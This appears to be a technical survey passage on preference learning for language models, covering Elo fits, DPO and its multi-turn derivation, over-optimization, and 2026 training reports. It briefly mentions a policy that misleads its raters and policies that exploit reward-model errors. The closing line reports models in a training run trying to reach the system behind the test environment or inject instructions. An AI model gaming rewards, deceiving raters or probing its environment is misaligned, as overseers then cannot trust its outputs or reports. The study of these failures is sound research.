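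| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo did better than both richer models on the Arena votes, even though the test had rejected the model behind it. To explain such results, Tang and colleagues split the loss into two parts. One is the loss of the best fixed model of the given type in hindsight, which they call the misspecification error, although it also includes randomness that no model could predict. The other is regret, the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. Elo is a form of gradient descent, and its average regret shrinks in proportion to √(N/T) for N players and T games, even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong or players' skills change. Richer models can have a lower misspecification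 error, but they have more parameters to learn. With only 53 games per tennis player, regret matters more and Elo does better. The richer models do better on Hearthstone, where each "player" is a type of card deck and there are far more games per player.

Sparse data cannot explain the Arena result, because each chatbot had about 23,000 votes. On the Arena data, the best Elo2k fit in hindsight was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit, so allowing for cycles gained almost nothing. The Bradley-Terry model therefore seems to be only slightly wrong about the Arena votes. All the systems predicted these votes poorly in absolute terms. A forecaster who correctly gave the favourite a 63% chance in every match would get a loss of 0.6607.

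This is only weak evidence about reward models. The Arena compares whole chatbots, and their win rates average over many prompts and voters. Cycles among individual answers to the same prompt could cancel out in these averages.

Elo can also rank players wrongly, even with unlimited data. In an example by Tang and colleagues, five players have a clear order of strength, and player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time. But player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of those games, while player 2 plays only players 1 and 4. Elo gives player 3 a rating of 4.60 and player 2 a rating of 0.89, which implies that player 2 would beat player 3 only about 2% of the time. Elo's predictions are still right for every pair that actually plays, so testing them on the recorded games would not reveal the error.

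### Why a score that predicts votes can be unsafe to optimize

A reward model can go wrong in the same way. Developers test it on comparisons between ordinary responses, but the trained policy may favour a response that nobody compared. Suppose a reward model correctly gives 0 to every response except one, which deserves −5 but gets 10. If the reference policy produces that response one time in a million, a test on 100,000 random comparisons would probably miss it. With β = 0.5, the best regularized policy would produce it 99.8% of the time.

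Theorem 4 bounds the reward error on every trajectory, which rules out large errors on the trajectories the policy ends up producing. P2R can meet this bound only because of realizability and the known link function. A low average loss on votes does not guarantee the bound, so the theorem does not cover a reward model whose errors are rare in the data but large on the trajectories the policy produces.

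The theorem also doesn't protect against mistakes by the raters. The "true" reward in the proof is whatever number drives the raters' choices. If raters tend to pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the wrong answer has the higher true reward, and a policy that gives it is optimal by definition. The same is true of a policy that misleads its raters. Switching to the von Neumann winner does not help, because it depends on the same choices.

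Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B to A by a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer A to B by a difference of 10. If these rewards are comparable between people, A's average reward is higher by 2.8. But A wins only 47% of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward in a Bradley-Terry fit and is also the von Neumann winner. The comparison oracle of Wang and colleagues doesn't distinguish one rater from another. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) instead gives each group of raters its own reward function, and uses the von Neumann winner when no reward functions fit. Separate rewards make the disagreement visible, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each group gets.

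## How the theory relates to training with PPO and DPO

Wang and colleagues designed P2R to prove a theorem. Developers who train chatbots with PPO do several things differently:

| | P2R | Usual PPO pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| When people compare outputs | During training, when the candidate rewards disagree | Before reinforcement learning starts |
| How the policy finds new behaviour | The algorithm explores deliberately | Developers sample from the current model |
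| What represents the reward | Every candidate that fits the comparisons | One fitted reward model |
| KL penalty | None | Yes, for moving away from the supervised model |

The last two rows are connected. P2R can detect an unfamiliar trajectory because its candidate reward functions assign it different rewards, but a single reward model scores an unfamiliar response like any other. The KL penalty partly compensates by keeping the policy close to the kind of responses that people compared, though it applies whether or not the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar ones.

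### How much exploration a pretrained model saves

Fitting a complete reward model first, as the PPO pipeline does, does not solve the exploration problem that Wang and colleagues point out unless good data already exist. In a maze with 20 junctions, two exits from each, and a single route to the goal, a random policy reaches the goal about once in a million runs. Until it does, no comparison can show that people like the goal.

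A pretrained language model comes close to providing such data. Random strings of words would almost never form a useful answer, but the model's first samples often do. What matters then is how often the reference policy already produces the responses that a better policy would give. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

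C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over responses y sampled from π

If the better policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100, and it rises to a million if the reference policy gives that response one time in a million. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows in proportion to C.

The mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues illustrate how good coverage can be. Their starting model found a correct solution to 60% of the training problems with 6 attempts per problem, and to 92.5% with 30. Preference training then made correct solutions more frequent, but it hardly changed which problems the model could solve at all. With more than 16 attempts per test problem, the models solved about the same share before and after training.

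So pretraining removes most of the difficulty for tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds. Ordinary sampling may explore well enough for those tasks, as the results on greedy sampling also suggest. Long tasks are harder because a model that chooses correctly 80% of the time gets 20 choices in a row right in about 1% of runs, and 100 in a row in about two runs out of ten billion.

### Deriving DPO

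DPO starts from the best policy under the KL-regularized objective, which for a prompt x and a response y is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

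The term β log Z(x) cancels between two responses A and B to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)] ),

where σ is the logistic curve. With β = 0.5, for example, a policy that doubles the probability of A and halves that of B implies a reward difference of 0.69, or a 67% chance that people prefer A.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the logarithm for the rejected one falls faster. Xiong and colleagues saw their models' reasoning collapse within a few training steps at a high learning rate. A lower rate, together with fresh samples from the current model, prevented this.

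### Several turns and the role of luck

Xiong and colleagues extended the derivation to several turns. Let s_h be the history before turn h and a_h the model's action at that turn, after which the environment responds. Preferences compare only complete trajectories, each of which has a reward u.

They work backwards from the last turn, which is an ordinary single-turn problem. The value V(s) of a history is the regularized reward that the best policy can expect from there on. The value of an earlier action is the average of V over the replies it might get, and the best policy multiplies the action's reference probability by the exponential of that average divided by β, then rescales. For every turn but the last, taking logarithms gives

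E[V(s_{h+1})] = β log( π_h(a_h|s_h) / π_ref,h(a_h|s_h) ) + V(s_h).

At the last turn, u takes the place of the average on the left. Adding up all H turns gives

u = β Σ_h log( π_h(a_h|s_h) / π_ref,h(a_h|s_h) ) + V(s₁) + Σ_{h<H} ( V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})] ).

The paper uses η for β, and two of its intermediate equations omit the factor in front of the logarithm.

V(s₁) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two trajectories share one. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the environment's replies were than expected. It vanishes if the history fully determines each reply, as it usually does when an interpreter runs code. The multi-turn DPO loss then has the same form as before, with the logarithms added up over the model's own turns and the interpreter's text left out. (The loss as printed in the paper has the winning and losing trajectories swapped. The gradient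 printed later has them the right way round.)

If the replies are random, the loss attributes the effects of luck to the model's actions. Suppose a web search leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, while answering from memory is always worth 0.5. The two actions are equally good on average. When a lucky search wins a comparison, the reward difference of 0.5 is entirely due to luck, but the loss can only attribute it to the decision to search. To fit that one difference with β = 0.1, the policy would have to multiply the odds of searching rather than answering from memory by about 150.

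Unlucky searches have an equal and opposite effect, so the errors cancel over many comparisons in this symmetrical case, but not in general. Under the logistic link, the gamble in Lemma 2 has a lower average reward than the safe action but wins 50.5% of comparisons against it. With β = 0.1 and unlimited data, multi-turn DPO would multiply the odds of gambling by about 1.2, when the correct factor is about 0.8.

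Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to predict V and subtracting the estimated luck. They did not test this, and they note that it would blur the distinction between DPO and classical reinforcement learning. Without this correction, their method does not suit conversations with people or other unpredictable environments.

### The mathematics experiments

Xiong and colleagues first fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 510,000 solutions that use a Python interpreter. They then ran three rounds of preference training, each on a different third of 60,000 problems. In each round they collected 30 attempts per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. They used a program to check the final answers and paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one, which gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round.

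No person compared the answers, so the experiment does not test how the method handles noisy human judgment. The labels also don't follow the Bradley-Terry model that the derivation assumes. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, Bradley-Terry predicts that the correct answer wins 73% of the time, but here it always won. The check was imperfect too, because the language models sometimes gave a memorized answer after faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore removed attempts that reached the correct answer after the model had ignored an error in its code.

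These are the results for Gemma-1.1-it-7B, as the percentage of test problems solved. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH is harder.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Imitating correct attempts | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| Repeated single-turn DPO | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| Multi-turn DPO, round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Multi-turn DPO, round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
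| Multi-turn DPO, round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-turn DPO with a fixed reference | 79.9 | 48.0 |

Single-turn DPO here treats the interpreter's output as if the model had written it. Multi-turn DPO scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on both tests for all four models. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them because they consistently favor multi-turn DPO.

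The choice of reference policy made a bigger difference. In the main runs, the researchers replaced the reference after each round with the newly trained model, so the penalty limited the change within a round but not the total distance from the starting model. Keeping the original reference lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a looser limit works here because checking answers gives a more accurate reward than the one used in chatbot training. Their best setup is therefore closer to the unpenalized objective of the 2023 theory than to the usual PPO pipeline.

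The strength of the penalty within each round still affected the final results, which were better at 0.1 than at 0.01 or 0.5. The weakest penalty produced the largest gain in the first round, but the model's attempts then seem to have become too similar to provide useful pairs.

The paper also proves a regret bound for interactions with several turns. The bound covers random replies because the algorithm estimates the environment as well as the reward. For many standard problems, the regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. But the theorem assumes realizability and a second policy that explores where the algorithm is most uncertain, whereas the experiments mixed samples from successive models. The bound also contains the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the range of the reward. This factor grows exponentially with B, as it does for P2R, from about 5 when B is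 1 to about 22,000 when B is 10.

### When the reward or policy class is wrong

DPO needs its own form of realizability, because the language model must be able to represent the best policy. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared DPO with two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimizes the policy. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization:

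| What the learner can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| True reward and best policy | Both methods find the best policy |
| True reward only | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not |
| Best policy only | DPO finds the best policy, RLHF may not |
| Neither | Equal if the two classes match, otherwise either can win |

An example shows how DPO can fail in the second case. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A (reward 5) 1% of the time, and otherwise gives B (reward 1) or C (reward 0) equally often. The learner can represent only two policies. The first correctly favours B over C but leaves A at 1%, and the second gives A half of the time and B and C a quarter each. With β = 1, the first policy has a regularized value of 0.66 and the second has 1.14, so RLHF picks the second. But 96% of the comparisons between different answers are between B and C, so the first policy fits the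 comparisons better and DPO picks it.

Online DPO, which samples from the current policy during training, does not always close this gap. But it can beat both methods when the reward and policy classes match and the learner can represent neither the true reward nor the best policy.

Shi and colleagues argue that the second case is more realistic than the third. A reward model only scores a finished response, while a policy must choose each word in view of everything that might follow, which can be a more complicated function. DPO can also need more data for this reason. In one constructed task, the reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, the error of a practical reward-learning method is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, these bounds are about 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants. Beyond roughly a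 million comparisons, the first bound becomes the larger one.

Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the second and third cases. With fewer comparisons, explicit reward learning also held up better than DPO. These models are small by current standards, and another model supplied the "true" reward.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward model, so the learned reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this when the comparisons come from a fixed dataset.

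A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses is accurate mainly on those responses. Its average error under a new policy π is at most

√( C(π) × mean squared error under π_ref ).

If the mean squared error is 0.01, this bound is 0.2 when C is 4 and 10 when C is 10,000. The KL divergence grows much more slowly. For a policy that always gives one particular response, it equals the natural logarithm of C, so it rises from 1.4 to 9.2.

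Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows in proportion to C. Their algorithm, χPO, is DPO with log(π/π_ref) replaced by π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), plus a limit on extreme values. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million response deserves a score of −5 but gets 10. With β = 0.5, the KL-regularized policy produces this response 99.8% of the time, while the policy with the combined penalty produces it about 18 times in a million. The combined penalty would suppress a rare response that really is excellent just as strongly.

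On a summarization task, χPO was much less sensitive to its settings, but its best result was hardly better than DPO's. The table shows win rates:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The theorem guarantees that χPO learns a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well. The theorem assumes realizability, and its error bound still grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

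Developers can also collect new comparisons during training, as P2R does, by labeling fresh samples from the current model, but this doesn't always work better than using a fixed set. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO either on their own responses or on a fixed set of responses from elsewhere, with another model as the judge. One round on its own responses raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a standard test by 9.5 points, against 3.1 for the fixed set. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from the fixed set. After a round on the fixed set, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses. A weak model may need training on better and more varied answers before comparisons of its own samples become useful.

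### What developers used in 2026

DPO was still in use in 2026. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, and as much easier to implement and tune. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, lists both DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for preference training. GRPO is related to PPO. It scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

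*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses GRPO with a learned reward model rather than DPO, so that the reward applies to the model's own responses instead of a fixed dataset. It uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. In this kind of RLHF, no human compares responses from the model being trained.

Much of the reinforcement learning in recent reports uses rewards from programs that check the model's responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on such rewards as the primary stage, followed by software engineering tasks and then a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA combined training on such rewards with RLHF, sending each response to either a checking program or a reward model. For instance, a C++ program earned a reward of 1 if it got full credit on its tests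 and 0 otherwise. These reports all concern open models, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models.

One reason to prefer checkable rewards is the risk of over-optimizing a learned reward model. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, avoided neural reward models because large-scale training might exploit their errors, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Jin's work on theorem proving also uses checkable rewards, since a proof checker can verify whether a proof is correct.

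When the reward is checkable, the algorithm observes it directly and needs neither comparisons nor a link function. Whether preferences are harder to learn from than rewards is then a question only for qualities that no program can check, such as tone. The KL penalty may also be dropped. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five training runs with a clipped, PPO-style objective and no KL term. The runs for search and knowledge work in *K2-Horizon* (2026) still use a simple form of deliberate exploration, a small bonus for keeping the model's choices varied.

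Checkable rewards can still be wrong or open to cheating. In the tool-use run on expert-built tasks, developers set the reward to −0.25 whenever the model tried to reach the system behind the test environment or inject instructions.
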